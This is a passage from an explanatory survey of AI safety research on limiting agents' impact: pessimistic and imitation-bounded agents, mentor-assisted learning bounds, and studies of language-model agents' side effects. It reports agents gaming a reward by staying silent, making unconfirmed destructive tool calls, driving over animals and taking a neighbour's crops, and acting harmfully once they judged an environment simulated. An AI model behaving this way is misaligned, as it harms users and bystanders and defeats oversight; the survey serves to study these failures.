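The proof is closely related to the proof that the pessimistic agent respects precedent. For every theory of the human, there is a slightly longer one that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts that the human will pursue U with great skill. Data from before E fit both theories equally well, so the imitator has to give the longer one some weight. The pessimistic agent also has an untested theory, that all reward ends after E, and this theory deters it. In an agent that only has to stay close to an imitator, the untested theory instead permits ruthless behaviour,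 by making it count as something the human might have done.

More training data hardly helps, because simple events that have never happened before remain possible for a very long time. Measuring closeness by *total variation distance* makes the problem worse. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent limited by this distance raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for its objective, even if the base model copies the human perfectly.

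Another experiment used the language model Mixtral. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the unmodified base model played the student. After each of the student's replies, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 depending on how positive the reply sounded. The agent could diverge from the base model by at most 10 or 20 nats in total over a conversation of 256 tokens (short pieces of text).

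With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty reply counted as neutral, which received a reward of 0.5. The agent used much of its budget on its first few silences. After that, the base model also predicted silence, so staying silent used almost none of the budget. Averaged over the conversation, 20 nats is less than 0.08 per token, which looks like a tight limit if one checks only the average. With 10 nats, the agent could not stay silent throughout, but it used nearly all its budget trying.

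A budget of 10 nats lets an agent commit to behaviour that has a probability of about 1 in 22,000 under the base model. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations includes a teacher who repeatedly stays silent after remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." GPT-3.5-turbo, used as a judge, rated the base model's teaching above that of the 10-nat agents in 85 per cent of comparisons and above that of the 20-nat agents in 89 per cent.

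The silence was a means to reward, and keeping the agent close to the imitator didn't prevent it. The experiment supports the theory's claim that an agent can switch to simple behaviour while departing little from the imitator. It doesn't test what happens after an unprecedented event, and Cohen and colleagues say that the model and the training were too weak to show the predicted failure in full.

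Their remedy is to measure closeness to the pessimistic imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, which assigns each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the human gives it. Suppose one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The imitator assigns them 0.4 and 0.3, and asks the human to act with the remaining probability of 0.3. If the true model of the human is among the plausible ones, the imitator never overestimates how likely the human is to take an action. An agent within a given budget of the imitator is then also within that budget of the human, and can't do anything the human would never do.

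This guarantee concerns actions, so it also covers a fuse that the human would never light, however long the fuse burns.

The agent may have to ask for help for a very long time. The cubes of its probabilities of asking are known to have a finite sum over all time, but asking with probability 1/√t at step t would satisfy this condition. That would mean about 2,000 questions in the first million steps, and the questions would never stop entirely. Nobody yet knows how to build the pessimistic imitator at a practical scale. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a first step, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the group might leave out a plausible model that matters.

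### Pessimism with a learned adversary

In *Safety cases for Pessimism*, Cohen also sketches a trainable version of the pessimistic agent. A network called the Adversary learns a model of the world. Training pushes this model to predict low rewards for the agent, but the model must still fit past observations and rewards almost as well as the best model available. The agent then learns by practising inside the Adversary's model. The designer can make the agent more pessimistic by letting the model fit the data less closely.

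Cohen's main example is lying. The designers provide training data in which every lie led to the lowest possible reward. One model that fits these data predicts punishment only for lies that people can detect, and another predicts punishment for all lies. The Adversary prefers the second model because it predicts lower rewards. The agent can then try new and subtle lies in the Adversary's world, where they fail, before it has a chance to tell them in the real world. He makes the same argument about tampering with feedback.

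The essay gives a template for an argument and reports no experiment. The ideal agent has a disaster model for every sufficiently simple event. But a neural network trained by gradient descent, which improves a model through many small adjustments, might never find the relevant disaster model, even if that model fits the data. The agent would then go ahead with an unprecedented action because the Adversary lacked a model of what could go wrong.

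An agent that considers too many possibilities may also be unable to act, because the Adversary can find a plausible way for every action to end badly. Cohen proposes to be pessimistic only about chosen questions, such as whether the agent is lying, and neutral about others, such as whether God hates people who do some ordinary thing. This would probably make the agent much more useful, but the designer would have to list the dangers in advance. The original agent was attractive because it didn't require such a list.

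Delay would remain a problem unless the Adversary predicted the disaster early enough. If lighting fuses was harmless in past data, the Adversary can lower the reward only when this fuse reaches its end, and an agent that discounts future rewards may still light it.

### Asking for help and counting the consequences

The agent of Plaut and colleagues asks a mentor what to do in unfamiliar states, and its average reward approaches the mentor's. The way the agent is compared with the mentor matters for delayed effects. Many earlier results compare the agent with a good policy only in the states the agent reaches. An agent that has entered a state from which it can never get a good outcome then counts as successful, because no policy could do better from there. Plaut and colleagues say the reward guarantee of Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent is one of these results.

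Plaut and colleagues instead start the agent and the mentor in the same state and let each follow its own path. *Regret* is the difference between their expected total rewards. Suppose the mentor leaves a fuse alone and the agent lights it. If the reward function accounts for the building, every step after the building is destroyed adds to the agent's regret, however long the fuse was.

They prove that total regret grows more slowly than the number of steps T. This bound also limits the chance of an early catastrophe. Suppose that with probability p the agent causes a catastrophe in the first half of its life, and then does worse than its mentor by 1 on every later step. This alone adds at least pT/2 to the expected regret. Unless the agent outperforms its mentor elsewhere, p must approach zero as T grows.

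The proof has three stages. The first converts a standard learner, which sees the right answer after every step, into one that sees the answer only when it asks. The second adds a rule for asking in unfamiliar states, which yields an agent that avoids catastrophe. The third shows that any method guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in every problem of the given kind also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor, without any change to the method. Avoiding catastrophe in only one environment would not ensure high reward, since an agent could do so by sitting still.

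The proof also assumes that the agent knows T in advance and that the mentor's behaviour belongs to a known class of policies. Its assumption that similar states are good guides to each other fails if two rooms look almost the same but only one has a gas leak, unless the measure of similarity accounts for the gas.

Ignoring constant factors, the bound on average regret per step shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions of the state space. The table shows how many steps the bound takes to fall to 1 per cent.

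| Dimensions of the state space | Steps needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10¹² |
| 10 | 10⁴⁴ |

These are worst cases, and a real environment may be much less demanding. Even so, the theorem shows only that safe learning is possible in principle. It doesn't show that safe learning is practical for an agent that sees the world through a camera.

The mentor also limits what the agent can achieve, since matching a mediocre mentor counts as success. Plaut and colleagues write that an earlier method by Kosoy lets the agent approach the best possible reward even if the mentor is imperfect, as long as the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. But that method requires a finite number of states, so the agent could eventually ask about every one.

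### Side effects of language-model agents

Language models already operate software and make decisions in simulated workplaces. The agents in the following studies had no impact penalty or rule about precedent, so their behaviour shows what an impact limit would have to prevent.

In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) built a simulated office in which an agent manages a calendar, a mailbox and a task list. They label each tool by its effect, and call a tool *destructive* if its effect can't be undone, as when it sends an email. The label on the action already accounts for the later effect, someone reading the message, so a program that checks the agent's record doesn't have to predict it.

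The small model Qwen3-4B made 94 destructive calls without the user's confirmation in 498 tasks, and in 10 per cent of tasks it changed something unrelated to the request. When the user had asked for an email or deletion, the unconfirmed action was a means to the task or the task itself, and lacked only confirmation. The unrelated changes did not help complete the request, so they were by-products from the user's point of view.

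Mistakes about identity are harder to classify. After extra training, one version of the model deleted the wrong one of two events with the same title in 12 of 29 cases. By Ward and colleagues' test, which uses the agent's own model of the world, it may well have intended to delete that event, because it believed this was the one the user meant.

Training on good examples almost eliminated the unconfirmed calls in the office, but didn't carry over well to an online shop with unfamiliar tools. There the original model made 7 unconfirmed payments, cancellations or refunds in 547 tasks, while versions trained on office examples made between 19 and 64. Telling the model which tools were destructive reduced the number only from 24 to 19. Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that the model had learned to confirm only for tools with particular names. An agent trained to respect precedent could fail in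 a similar way if it recognises only the kinds of novelty it met in training.

A variant trained on pairs of good and bad actions made only 5 unconfirmed calls in the shop. But more caution again came with less useful work, as the variant completed 67 per cent of the tasks there, compared with 84 per cent for a version that had the same amount of extra training without the bad examples.

In *HarvestBench*, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models would use fuel to avoid a side effect. Nine models drove simulated tractors to harvest corn. When an animal stood in the way, the model could drive over it without using extra fuel or go around it, which usually took 2 units. The model could also take corn from a neighbour's field. One version of the briefing included the driver's "morality" in the score without defining it, and the other left morality out of the score.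 The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Animals driven over, morality scored | Animals driven over, morality not mentioned | Neighbour's crops taken per shift, out of 5, morality scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% | 3.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% | 4.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% | 3.7 |
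| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% | 4.3 |

The animals' deaths were by-products, because the straight route would still save fuel if an animal were certain to die whichever way the tractor went. About a fifth of the detours used no extra fuel, and some models drove over animals even then, so saving fuel was not always the reason. Taking the neighbour's corn was a means to a larger harvest, because each delivery counted towards the total.

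Scoring morality greatly reduced the deaths in most of the models but made no significant difference to the theft. Brazilek and colleagues offer the explanation that the game prompted the model for a decision about each animal but never about whether to steal. This is simpler than concluding that an appeal to morality works on harms that are by-products and fails on harms that are means.

The models did respond to stated penalties. Driving over a rock used up 10 units of fuel and damaged the tractor, and no model hit more than about 1 per cent of the rocks in its way. When the briefing listed the treatment of animals as part of the score, the share of animals driven over fell below 1 per cent for both models tested. An impact penalty can apparently work very well when it covers the right effect, but here someone had named the effect in advance.

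The unspecific appeal to morality was easily weakened. Adding four points about how the tractor works, none of which mentioned animals, raised the share of animals that Claude Sonnet 5 drove over from about 3 to 18 per cent. In separate runs, the same model drove over 17 per cent of animals when a detour used 1 unit of fuel and 39 per cent when it used 8, much as an agent with a fixed penalty weight causes more damage when the shortcut is worth more.

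In a 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic tested two of its models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, in a simulated replication of a scenario involving an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5. Both newer models took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5 had, but still at rates that Anthropic called concerning. The rates alone don't show whether the harm was a means, such as breaking into a server to get a file, or a by-product, such as crashing the server along the way.

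The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. They were right, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world. A model that treats simulated damage as harmless might be more careful with a real server, but it might also mistake a real server for a simulated one.
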